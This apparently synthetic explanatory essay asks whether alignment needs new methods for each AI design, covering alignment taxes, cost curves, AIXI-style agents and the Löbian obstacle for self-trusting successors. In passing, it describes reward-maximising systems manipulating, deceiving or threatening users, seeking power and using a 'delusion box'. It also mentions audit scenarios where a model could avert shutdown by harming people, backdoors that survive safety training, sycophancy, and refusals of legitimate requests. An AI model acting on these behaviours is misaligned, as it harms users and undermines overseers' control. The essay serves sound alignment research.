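# Asymptotic Alignment Difficulty: Does Each New AI Design Need New Alignment Methods?

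## The claim and the background it needs

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend. People in the field often speak of "solving" alignment, which implies that the problem will one day be solved for good. *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI*, by the pseudonymous forum writer interstice (2022), suggests that this may never happen. It defines a solution as a cheap, easily scaled method that could align an AI of any capability level to any goal. Without such a method, every new kind of AI system would need new alignment work.

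The claim is unusual because "nobody" includes AI systems. A familiar plan is for human researchers to get as far as they can, then hand the hard parts to an AI system good enough to do the research. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025), an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, says he thinks this is a very good plan, but that people should still work on the hard parts themselves. If interstice is right, the plan might align the next system, and perhaps the one after that, without ever producing a method that works for all of them.

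interstice put no number on how likely this is, and gave three reasons for taking it seriously: neural networks are messy inside, an AI that cares about the far future has to carry its goals through a very long series of redesigns and copies, and competition favours whoever spends least on alignment.

### AI designs and where their behaviour comes from

An AI design is the architecture, training procedure and surrounding machinery that together produce an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred independent experts helped write, gives the standard account of all three.

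A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that pass numbers from one layer to the next. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. The layout of the network is its architecture. Most leading models share one architecture, the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism helps the network pick out the parts of its input that matter most at a given point, such as the words that determine the meaning of a sentence.

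Training sets the weights. The network produces an output, and an algorithm measures how far it is from the desired output, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but has no particular tendency to be helpful. In post-training, developers may train it on examples of the behaviour they want, reward outputs that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or reward answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding.

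No one chooses the individual weights or writes a goal into the network. If the finished model can be said to have a goal, that goal came from all those small adjustments.

Developers turn a model into a usable system by adding software around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that puts several models, such as GPT-5, behind a chat window and adds web access and filters. Developers also write "scaffolding", software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through a long task as an agent.

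Any of these parts can change without the others changing. Much of the recent gain in ability came from training models to write out long chains of reasoning and from giving them better scaffolding, and size mattered less than it had before. So there is no sharp line between a new design and a bigger copy of an old one. Where one draws the line affects how strong the evidence is, because an alignment method that still works after a tenfold increase in size has passed an easier test than one that still works after a change in how the network learns.

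### What it means to align a system

Researchers use "alignment" in several senses. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes three concepts of alignment and argues that a measure which promotes it in one sense can set it back in another. Paul Christiano's narrow definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) fits interstice's claim best: an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do".

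This statement is about the AI's motives, not its competence. Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is doing their best. If the assistant buys apples because they believe H likes them, when H actually prefers oranges, the assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned. An aligned AI can also misread instructions, overlook side effects, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. The last of these mistakes matters a good deal for interstice's claim. H can also be an AI. In interstice's example, a system that wants to make paperclips needs a successor that wants the same, so H is the original paperclip-maker.

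Christiano conceded that the definition is extremely imprecise. "What H wants" is hard to define, harder in Christiano's view than "trying", and it is unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to a machine. Christiano rejects the idea that a network's motive is whatever its training rewarded, because evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet most people do not spend their lives trying to maximise it.

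An alignment method is a procedure that makes systems of some design aligned, or that checks whether they are. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an example of the first kind. Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) describes an example of the second, the automated audits that Anthropic uses. In these audits, one AI agent puts the model under test into a compromising scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model could prevent by harming people, and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Another model then judges the transcript.

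### The alignment tax

Aligning a system usually means extra cost, delay or lost performance compared with an unaligned system. Alignment researchers call this the alignment tax. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Leike also gives the most useful breakdown of the tax, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which draws on Leike's earlier work at OpenAI. The first part is lost performance. Leike proposes to measure this by the extra computing power an aligned model needs to match the unaligned model, so if it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. The second part is the cost of development, which includes researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who give feedback. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built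 by training GPT-3 to follow instructions, Leike roughly guessed that this was 5 to 20 per cent of the cost of developing GPT-3. The third part is delay. OpenAI's alignment training took about nine months the first time.

The tax can even be negative. In OpenAI's tests, people on average preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, because the original was so hard to get help from. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* notes that this comparison leaves out the usefulness lost to safety restrictions, for instance when a model refuses a legitimate request. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that alignment must always make a model less useful.

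More recent work describes the alignment tax in much the same way. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), on a technique that adds synthetic data about AI behaviour to the pre-training mix, uses the term "safety tax" for both the difficulty of implementing a technique and any loss of general ability. Companies also still lose time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to the company's next model on 30 November 2026, as reported in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei puts the delay at six weeks or more and calls it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Some of that time is for securing the model's weights against theft, so not all of it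 is alignment tax.

### Why "asymptotic"

By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could produce "a pretty good model" in three months instead of nine, because it could reuse so much of the data and code. Leike warned against concluding from this trend that alignment was becoming routine. He argued that more capable models will at some point stop responding to the same techniques, in particular once they do work that people struggle to evaluate.

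Whether the line keeps falling is a question about asymptotic behaviour, which is what a sequence does in the long run, regardless of its first few terms. If we number AI designs in order of appearance, *t*ₙ is the share of all available resources that goes into aligning design *n*. Alignment becomes asymptotically easy if *t*ₙ shrinks towards zero, so that for any share above zero, however small, *t*ₙ stays below it from some design onwards. The case that worries interstice is the one where *t*ₙ never drops below some fixed share greater than zero.

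The wording comes from the discussion under the post. One reader objected that if messy models are too hard to align, people (or AI systems) should not build them. interstice replied that messiness is a matter of degree, and that restricting oneself to cleaner designs is itself a tax. The claim was that this tax, as a fraction of total resources, might stay "bounded away from zero for a long subjective time", where subjective time is measured by the amount of thinking done rather than by the calendar.

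We can learn little about asymptotic difficulty from how hard the next design is to align. Suppose, for illustration, that aligning four successive designs takes 40, 20, 10 and 5 per cent of the available resources, and that the share keeps halving. Alignment is hard at first, but the share it needs approaches zero. Now suppose instead that the share stays at 3 per cent for every design. This second series fits interstice's claim, even though it needs a smaller share at each of the first four steps.

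This also limits what anyone can learn from experience. No finite run of designs can prove that a sequence tends to zero or that it doesn't, so a record of the past tax is useful only alongside some reason to expect the trend to hold or break. interstice's "long subjective time" is a slightly looser condition than a true limit, since a tax that lasted a very long time and then vanished would still meet it.

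The share would fall toward zero if somebody found what Leike calls an "indefinitely scalable solution", because the cost of finding it is paid only once. If the discovery costs *C* and each of *n* designs costs *R* to build, the discovery adds a fraction *C*/(*nR*) to the cost of each design, which tends to zero as *n* grows. Leike contrasts this with a situation in which each generation of AI needs its own round of alignment work. If every round costs a fifth of *R*, the share stays at a fifth.

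The forum discussion leaves out that needing new methods for every design is not quite enough to keep the tax above a floor. If the research for each design costs the same while the designs get more and more expensive, its share of the total cost falls towards zero. The cost of the research also has to grow roughly as fast as the other costs.

### Impossibility, and the trouble with current models

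The claim that alignment might never be solved is weaker than the claim that it is impossible, though some people do hold the stronger view. Jasper Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that alignment rests on "a fundamental logical contradiction". Impossibility is the far end of the alignment tax scale, which LessWrong's reference entry *alignment tax* labels "Max Tax". At that point, a system loses all of its performance when it is aligned, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI.

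interstice's claim needs nothing so drastic. At one point the post supposes that a reasonable effort yields an aligned system 99 per cent of the time, and argues that even this could leave an AI with very long-range plans facing exorbitant costs. It would be consistent with the claim for every AI system ever built to be aligned, provided somebody did the work and paid for it each time. If alignment were impossible then of course no cheap general method would exist either, but the inference does not run backwards.

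A different claim is that alignment never ends because the parties to it keep changing. *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares alignment to raising children and expects continuous adjustment as people, AI systems and their surroundings change. That could be true even if the world settled on a single AI design. The essay *alignment is infinite* comes closer to interstice. It treats alignment as an endless field of study, like mathematics, but holds that people can and should develop broadly applicable methods.

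Much also depends on what counts as a solution. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith counts the problem as solved if people avoid a takeover by misaligned AI, get the main benefits of superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people), and get at least some of those benefits from superintelligent agents. He deliberately does not require the techniques to keep working up to the most intelligent system physics allows. So interstice could be right even if people solve alignment in Carlsmith's sense.

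The claim is also not a criticism of today's models, on which the evidence is mixed. Hubinger judged in late 2025 that most current language models were "pretty well aligned". Leike reported in January 2026 that fairly simple additions to training had reduced one kind of misbehaviour by AI agents to "essentially 0" in Anthropic's models from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. But Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had decided in September 2026 not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

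Hubinger and Leike both report good news but infer little from it about later systems, because people can still read what current models write and see what is wrong with it. Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode". Hubinger describes how hard the rest might be using a scale from a colleague, Chris Olah, which runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Hubinger considers the Apollo level a real possibility. Apollo was a single enormous effort that came to an end, but interstice asks whether the problem would come back with every new design. That question applies equally to a problem only as hard as the steam engine.

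## What a cheap, general alignment method would be

interstice asks for a cheap, easily scaled method, but doesn't say how cheap, or what changes in AI it would have to survive. Paul Christiano had dealt with both questions some years earlier in a blog post, *Scalable AI control*. The post is undated, but Christiano last edited the index page for the series, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* (2016), on 2 February 2016, so it probably dates from about then. By "AI control" Christiano meant roughly what people now call alignment.

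Christiano wanted a scalable approach, one that keeps working, and preferably works better, as AI improves. He wanted to avoid techniques that would eventually break down or "require continuous innovation in order to keep pace with AI capabilities". interstice more or less claims that nobody will ever find a scalable approach.

Very few algorithms work in a radically different setting without changes, so Christiano also specified how much adaptation was acceptable. Christiano would accept a technique that made future AI systems 1 per cent harder to deploy, or one that took a constant amount of work to apply to new problems, but objected to techniques that rely on future people to make new discoveries, or to do extra work that is unknown in size or large compared with all AI research.

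This standard is a little more forgiving than interstice's. If alignment always added an overhead of 1 per cent, interstice's claim would be literally true, because the overhead would never drop below a fixed share, but Christiano would be very happy with that result. A permanent 1 per cent probably wouldn't matter much, so the claim is only interesting if the floor is a good deal higher.

### Scalable with respect to what?

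AI does not advance along a single scale of capability, so Christiano thought a technique could be meaningfully called scalable only with respect to a particular kind of progress. The easier kinds to handle are foreseeable, such as faster computers, better optimisation, or richer classes of model. More ambitious researchers could try to cover techniques that are impractical today, or developments that nobody has anticipated. He thought the foreseeable kinds were hard enough to start with.

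In reinforcement learning, a system learns from a reward signal. To test an alignment method for such systems, we can imagine them getting better at obtaining reward until, in the limit, they always choose the output with the highest reward. If the method still works in the limit, it does not depend on the system being weak.

One simple method that fails this test is giving the user a button to reward the system whenever it completes a task. This would work for a weak system, but one that plans parties better than its user will learn to produce plans that look good to the user, whether or not they are good. And because its only goal is reward, a strong enough system is liable to manipulate, deceive or threaten the user to get more.

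In Christiano's other example, a model learns from recordings of an expert driver to predict what the expert would do, and its predictions control the car. However good the learning gets, the car never drives much better than a person. It even copies a person's delay of a few hundred milliseconds in reacting to brake lights. A system trained to reach the destination quickly and smoothly without crashing would eventually outperform it. A method can therefore fail to scale by losing either alignment or performance, so extreme caution is not a general solution.

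Christiano also guessed that doing nothing at all would scale to the progress that actually occurs. On this view, by the time people are good at building AI systems that do anything, they would also be good at building ones that do what people want. He offered this as a statement of optimism, without arguing for it. He still wanted scalable methods, partly as a hedge and partly because he thought imagining less lucky futures was a good way to find research problems.

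In slides also titled *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) restated the problem as matching a competitor. Given a benchmark AI and the ingredients it is made from, the task is to find an "aligned analog" that is nearly as efficient and stays so as the ingredients improve. Christiano then noted that this is a "different problem for each possible AI".

The worked example is for model-free reinforcement learning, where the system learns which actions lead to reward without building an explicit model of its surroundings. One slide has a few lines of code that import a reinforcement learning algorithm and use it to define a "hopefully aligned agent". Switching to a better algorithm then requires changing only the import. According to the slides, anything beyond model-free reinforcement learning would need more work.

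How much more could depend on how different the next design is. In *A possible stance for AI control research*, Christiano considers the objection that someone who had followed this advice decades ago would have studied how to align expert systems, programs that reason with hand-written rules, and "today it would not do much good". Christiano replied that the research would still have been a good bet. Even a 10 per cent chance of such systems going far beyond human level, which Christiano thought a pessimistic estimate for the time, would have been a strong reason to do it, and more abstract work would have aged about as badly. That may be a good answer about where to put research effort, but in giving it Christiano also concedes that the assumptions behind such work fit present-day systems poorly. A method can therefore be scalable in Christiano's sense and still need replacing when AI changes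 in kind.

### One method for every design, or a method for each

Two statements about alignment are easy to confuse:

- There is a method that aligns every design (∃*M* ∀*D*).
- For every design, there is a method that aligns it (∀*D* ∃*M*).

The first statement implies the second, but not the reverse, just as every lock can have a key without there being a master key. interstice doubts that there is a cheap method of the first sort, but can still accept the second statement. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible has to reject the second as well, at least for some designs.

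The distinction is less clear than the symbols suggest, because "method" can be defined very broadly. If every design has its own method, one could combine them into a single procedure that looks up the design in a table and applies whatever the table lists. This procedure covers every design, but it is no use for a new one until somebody has filled in the entry. If each entry takes new research, the procedure is a single method in name only. But if some routine can work out the entry from a description of the design with little work, that routine is the general method. An AI system that reliably did the research at low cost would qualify, so interstice's claim has to cover AI researchers as well as human ones.

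In a middle case, each method covers many designs but none covers them all. *alignment is infinite* describes something like this when it recommends developing broadly applicable methods while calling the work "an infinite endeavor". Suppose one method works for ten designs, the next for a hundred and the one after that for a thousand. People would always need to develop another method eventually, but less and less often.

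A general method need not work for designs that nobody has a reason to build. In his slides, Christiano sets the goal of an aligned system that nearly matches each benchmark, but he doesn't specify how much the aligned system and the benchmark have in common. The Alignment Research Center, which he founded, is pursuing a more demanding goal, a formal statement that covers all neural network architectures.

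A cheap, general-purpose method is one procedure that works across the designs people or AI systems have reason to build, needs little or no new research when the design changes, and raises costs by only a small percentage. Such a method might not exist, either because every design needs its own research or because any method that works everywhere is too expensive to use.

### What people pay for

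Jan Leike's three taxes cover lost performance, development costs, and delay. It helps to split development costs into research and computing, because the two grow for different reasons. Researchers don't have to find a method again for each copy of a system, but a method that relies on extra computing may use it every time the system runs. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes the resources needed to create a safe AI from those needed to use it. If safety meant running a system a thousand times slower, the system could lose most of its usefulness, even if the method had taken little research to find.

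Research may not grow much with the size of the system. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike says that most of the development cost of InstructGPT was independent of the model's size, and that a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken similar effort. (In practice companies do spend more on aligning larger models, because more is at stake.)

Leike also considers AI systems that do the alignment research themselves. Suppose the computing for this research would cost 1 per cent as much as developing the next generation, but alignment hampers these systems so much that they need eleven times as much computing. The research would still cost only 11 per cent as much as developing the next generation. This works only if alignment does not hamper the next generation much more than the current one, since otherwise the losses compound.

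*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical theory of the performance lost to alignment. It treats a network's internal state as a point in a high-dimensional space and assumes that the network represents things as directions in that space. Some directions matter for the model's abilities, and another matters for its safety. The tax rate is the squared projection of the safety direction onto the space of abilities. The rate is zero if the safety direction is at right angles to that space, a quarter if the angle is 60 degrees, and one if the safety direction lies entirely within the space.

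Young then derives how the performance tax changes as models grow. Part of it comes from fitting too much into too few dimensions, and this part vanishes as dimensions are added. The rest comes from the structure of the data and stays. So if the theory is right, making a model larger will not always bring the tax to zero. But this result depends on the assumption about directions, and making a model larger is a much smaller change than replacing it with a different kind of system.

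Delay is the hardest to put on the same scale as the others. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes two projects in a race where the first to finish gains a decisive advantage. One project builds a system that is twice as capable at half the price, but loses because it takes 100 days longer. If AI instead took over the economy over several decades, the 100 days would hardly matter. Any single figure for the alignment tax therefore includes a guess about how much delay matters.

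### Four cost curves

A made-up example shows how these costs can behave over a long series of designs. Suppose that building design *n* costs 100 × 3ⁿ in some unit of resources, starting from *n* = 1, so that each design costs three times as much as the last. Alignment might cost:

- (a) 50, once
- (b) 50 for every design
- (c) 20 per cent of the building cost for every design
- (d) 10 × 4ⁿ for design *n*

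The table gives the cost of alignment, with its size relative to the building cost in brackets.

| Design | Building cost | (a) | (b) | (c) | (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 50 (17%) | 50 (17%) | 60 (20%) | 40 (13%) |
| 3 | 2,700 | 0 | 50 (1.9%) | 540 (20%) | 640 (24%) |
| 5 | 24,300 | 0 | 50 (0.2%) | 4,860 (20%) | 10,240 (42%) |
| 8 | 656,100 | 0 | 50 (0.008%) | 131,220 (20%) | 655,360 (99.9%) |
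| 9 | 1,968,300 | 0 | 50 (0.003%) | 393,660 (20%) | 2,621,440 (133%) |

For the first design, (d) is the cheapest of the four, but from the ninth design on, aligning a system by (d) costs more than building it. The recurring cost of (b) is negligible, totaling 450 over nine designs, compared with almost three million for building them.

These curves don't show whether anyone needs a new method, which is a separate question from how many resources alignment takes. (b) could represent nine separate discoveries, each made from scratch by a small team. (d) could represent a single well-known method, such as a check on the finished system that takes longer and longer to run. In a comment on *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI*, interstice raised this possibility, warning that "exponential verification algorithms destroy any possibility of performance". That worry fits (c) and (d)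 but not (b).

The curves differ in how fast the cost of alignment grows compared with the cost of building. If alignment costs grow as a power of building costs, the exponent is 0 for (b), 1 for (c) and about 1.26 for (d). In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) tries to measure a similar exponent. For each type of risk, Canale models the effort needed to maintain a fixed safety target as *aN*^α, where *N* is capability, and assumes that the available budget grows in proportion to *N*. As models grow, alignment gets easier relative to the budget if α is below 1 and harder if it is above 1.

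Canale tested this on Qwen2.5, a family of language models, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The exponent was −0.05 for truthfulness and 0.48 for the dispositions models state when asked. At 0.48, a model 144 times larger needs only about eleven times the effort. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the estimate was 0.89, too uncertain to classify. Canale also could not classify a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. Training removed it quickly when the trigger was known, but safety training that did not target the trigger failed at four of the five sizes.

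The first two results look encouraging, and a smaller test on the newer Qwen3 models agreed with them. However, even there the exponent rose towards 1 among the largest models, so the average may make the trend look better than it is. These comparisons are also between bigger and smaller models from the same family, which is the easiest kind of change for a method to handle.

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) looks at the same question for dangerous technologies in general. Some problems are "once-and-done". Fire-resistant materials, for instance, also work in buildings far larger than anyone first had in mind. Others are "ongoing", like computer security, where advances in the underlying technology keep creating new ways to attack. Many are a mixture of the two. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but using them still makes every message slightly less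 efficient.

Cotton-Barratt argues that the tax must eventually stabilize. At technological maturity there is nothing important left to learn about building a technology or making it safe, so research ends and the tax includes only the resources needed to run the technology. If this is right, curve (d) cannot go on forever when it comes from research, but it could still last a very long time, which is enough for interstice.

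Cotton-Barratt also expects the tax to peak before it settles, probably while AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranks the height of this peak first among the factors that make safety hard to coordinate, and the long-run level last. This ranking seems fair, because a long-run tax of 5 per cent would matter little to anyone who could not get past a peak of 1,000 per cent first.

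### Which standards the claim threatens

*What is it to solve the alignment problem?* sets out several definitions of solving alignment that are stronger than Carlsmith's own. One is "safety at all scales", which means being in a position to build even the most powerful AI agents possible and use them safely. On the strictest reading, the same techniques have to work at every scale. Interstice's claim is a direct challenge to this version, since interstice denies that any such techniques would be cheap. On the looser reading, people can change techniques as they go, and the claim implies only that this may be expensive. Carlsmith would leave nearly all of this work to the first safe superintelligent systems, since people would not have done better if those systems tried their hardest and could not find a safe way to go further.

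The standard least likely to be met is "fully competitive safety", which requires keeping up with even extremely incautious actors. That takes an alignment tax close to zero, which interstice doubts anyone will achieve. Carlsmith asks only that the tax be low enough to avoid losing control, given the competition that actually exists. He also suspects that incaution has limits. An AI that cares about anything has some reason to care what its successor wants, so it might be hard to produce a line of AI systems that stay indifferent to what their successors want, generation after generation.

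"Permanent safety" means being secure against loss of control forever. People could achieve it by learning to build ever more capable systems safely and competitively, or by making sure that nobody builds them. The claim by interstice is a problem only for the first route. Carlsmith doesn't aim for permanent safety anyway, and thinks that seeking it seems like trying to control the future too much.

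He does not require "near-term safety" either, which covers roughly the first few decades after superintelligence. A claim about the long run could matter even in that period, because AI systems doing the designing could produce a great many redesigns.

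## Idealised agents, whose goals can be written in

An idealised agent is a mathematical model of an agent with an explicit goal and, usually, unlimited computing power. A general alignment method is easiest to imagine for these agents because the designer can write in the goal directly instead of relying on training to produce it.

The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter (2000) built from two older theories in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*. Decision theory covers how to choose between actions when one knows the probabilities of their outcomes. Solomonoff induction covers the case where the probabilities are unknown, by assigning a weight to every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, with shorter programs getting more weight. Hutter (2003) argued in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that the combination is the most intelligent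 unbiased agent possible. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer could run it exactly, but people can still prove theorems about it.

### The goal as a separate term

AIXI and its environment take turns. The agent takes an action *a* and receives an observation *o*, and the growing record of both is its history *h*. In Hutter's version each observation includes a number, the reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. The forum post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* describes a version that replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function *U*, which assigns a single number to the whole history. The value of a history is then:

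*V*(*h*) = *U*(*h*) if the agent's lifetime is over

*V*(*h*) = maxₐ Σₒ *ρ*(*o* | *ha*) × *V*(*hao*) otherwise

Here *ρ*(*o* | *ha*) is the agent's probability of observing *o* after history *h* and action *a*. For each action, the agent averages the value of what might happen next, assuming that it will keep choosing well, then takes the action with the highest average. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) defines a family of such agents, in which the probabilities and the utility function are specified separately. AIXI is the member of this family that gives each program a starting weight of 2^(−*l*), where *l* is the program's length in bits, and takes its utility from the reward.

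Suppose an agent has one action left, and *U* is 1 if it sees a paperclip and 0 if it doesn't. It thinks the left lever produces a paperclip with probability 0.6 and the right lever with probability 0.3, so it pulls the left one. If we install a better predictor that lowers the left lever's probability to 0.2, the agent pulls the right lever instead, but *U* is unchanged. A faster search through long plans would not change *U* either.

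So a single alignment method, writing the goal into *U*, works for this whole family however much the prediction and search improve. In Christiano's few lines of code, likewise, a better learning algorithm meant changing only the import. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) worked out the mathematics for a wide class of utility functions in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, and they suggest that a "modular and user-specifiable utility function" may be what alignment needs.

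How the agent pursues its goal still depends on *ρ*. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI never fully overcomes the bias in its starting probabilities, and that an unlucky choice of these can make all actions look equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime. Such an agent would be useless but still aligned by Christiano's definition.

### Why reward will not do

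Replacing the reward matters for the same reason that Christiano's reward button fails. According to Hibbard, Dewey (2011) argued in *Learning What to Value* that agents that maximise reward will alter their surroundings to get it, whether or not they achieve what their designers intended. Similarly, Wyeth and Hutter say that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it.

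A utility function over histories does not fully solve this, because a history contains only what the agent has seen. Hibbard describes a thought experiment by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau in which an agent can use a "delusion box", a device that changes its observations before they reach it. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent built to maximise reward, and even one built to reach a goal it can recognise from its observations, will choose to use the box, because only the box guarantees a perfect score.

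Hibbard's answer is to define utility on the agent's model of the world. The agent first infers what is going on outside it, then scores that. In one of his two examples, the agent earns utility by matching a hidden variable that it can only infer from other variables. It could overwrite its own observations, but that would worsen its guesses and lower its expected utility, so it leaves them alone. Hibbard says this is a demonstration by example, not a proof for a broad class of agents. It also relies on the world being somewhat random, because in a fully predictable world, an agent that had already learned the rules would lose nothing by overwriting its observations.

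### An agent that builds a successor

In the cases so far, the agent has stayed the same while somebody else upgraded its parts. interstice's claim is mostly about the harder case, in which the agent builds its own replacement.

Hibbard shows that, under some usual assumptions, an agent that could change its own utility function would choose not to, because it would judge the change by its current utility function. A paperclip-maker, for example, would reject a change that it foresees leading to fewer paperclips. But this comparison requires the agent to foresee what the changed version would do, and it generally can't if the successor is smarter.

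People are already in this position with chess programs. The Alignment Forum's reference page *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its builders trusted it to try to win because they understood how it searched for moves, and they did not need to know which moves it would play. An agent that builds a smarter successor needs the same sort of trust, based on how the successor chooses.

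In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) tried to model such an agent mathematically. They called it a tiling agent because it approves building very similar agents with the same goals, which do the same in turn, like a pattern of tiles. The simplest version runs into a problem they called the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose the agent reasons in a formal theory *T*, for instance the standard axioms of arithmetic. It performs an action *b* only if it has proved in *T* that *b* achieves its goal *G*, written *b* → *G*. Arithmetic can express facts about its own proofs, so let □*φ* stand for "*T* proves *φ*". The agent now considers building a successor with the same goal, rule and theory.

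1. By its own rule, the agent must first prove in *T* that the successor's actions will achieve *G*.
2. It can't list those actions in advance. It knows only that the successor will do *b* if it has found a proof, so that □(*b* → *G*) holds.
3. To get from there to *b* → *G*, the agent needs *T* to prove □*φ* → *φ*, where *φ* is the statement *b* → *G*. In words, "if *T* proves this, then it is true". Because it doesn't know what the successor will do, it needs this for every possible *b*.
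4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, is that if *T* proves □*φ* → *φ*, then *T* already proves *φ*.
5. So if *T* proved □(*b* → *G*) → (*b* → *G*) for every action *b*, it would also prove *b* → *G* for every action, including the disastrous ones.

Step 5 rules out the kind of trust the agent needs. If *T* is a sound theory, one that proves only true statements, then it can prove "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true" only for statements *S* that it already proves. The agent can therefore accept the successor's reasoning about an action only if it could have done that reasoning itself, which leaves little reason to build a smarter successor. The successor may be perfectly reliable, but the agent cannot prove it. A version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited memory and time, so the difficulty remains for them.

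The obvious repair is for the parent to use a stronger theory than its child. Call the child's theory *T*₀, and let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus, for each statement *φ*, the axiom "if *T*₀ proves *φ*, then *φ*". Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the new axioms assert the soundness of *T*₀, not of *T*₁. An agent that reasons in *T*₁ can approve a successor that reasons in *T*₀, but that successor can't approve another agent that uses *T*₀.

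We can postpone the problem by starting with a stronger theory. If an agent using *T*₂ can trust one using *T*₁, an agent using *T*₃ can trust one using *T*₂, and so on, then an agent that starts with *T*₁₀₀ can have a line of a hundred successors, each with a slightly weaker theory than its parent, before the line ends. This is an odd way for a self-improving system to develop, because its mathematics gets weaker with every generation and somebody has to decide at the start how many generations there will be. Even with a perfectly written goal and no mistakes, the simplest general method doesn't carry the goal forward indefinitely.

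### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the descent, but considered them only a partial answer. Two years later, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares (2015) reviewed the work in *Vingean Reflection* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment. They thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They kept working with proofs because nothing else at the time captured how an agent could reason about a successor whose actions it cannot predict.

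Proof is all or nothing, which suggests using probabilities instead. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it thinks for longer. If we treat these probabilities as prices in a betting market, the defining condition is roughly that no bettor who computes efficiently can make unlimited money while risking only a limited amount.

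Such a reasoner can have a kind of trust in its later self. Suppose it considers a statement *φ* on day *n*, and will return to it on some later day *f*(*n*). The self-trust theorem amounts to this:

ℙₙ(*φ*, given that ℙ_f(n)(*φ*) > *p*) ≳ *p*

That is, the reasoner is now at least about 90 per cent confident in *φ*, on the supposition that it will later be more than 90 per cent confident in *φ*. The figure is approximate because, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out, the reasoner has only limited-precision access to its future beliefs. The trust also covers conclusions that the reasoner reaches without proof, which goes well beyond what the agents in the 2013 paper could do.

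The self-trust theorem is stronger than the more familiar requirement that a reasoner should not expect its opinion to shift in a particular direction. Suppose a reasoner is 50 per cent sure of *φ* and expects to move to either 90 or 10 per cent, with equal chances. It meets the familiar requirement, because on average it expects no change. But it could still believe that *φ* is true exactly when it moves to 10 per cent, and so expect its future self to be reliably wrong, which the self-trust theorem rules out.

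However, a logical inductor only has beliefs. It has no goal and doesn't choose actions, so trust in later beliefs still has to be connected to trust in later decisions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies trust in decisions. It says an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance. The agents it studies maximise expected utility by updateless decision theory, which roughly means taking the action one would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

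Demski and colleagues' first theorem is almost immediate. If the agent settles its whole policy in a single calculation, and the world responds only to what it does and not to how it thinks, self-modification gains it nothing. They don't find this very satisfying, because no later decision is left for the agent to trust. Their best theorem lets the agent make each decision separately, knowing only the rule that the other decisions will follow. It requires that each self-modification change only one of the agent's responses. It also requires that the agent can estimate the value of its best future choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice, like a chess player who knows how strong their next move will be before finding it.

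Demski and colleagues describe these results as sketches and say that much practical advice from tiling theorems is still a long way off. They would like to base the theorems on logical induction, but an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and at any time it assigns probabilities to too few statements to fully describe its future beliefs. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, weakens the demanding assumption about future choices by allowing an error that vanishes on average as the agent learns.

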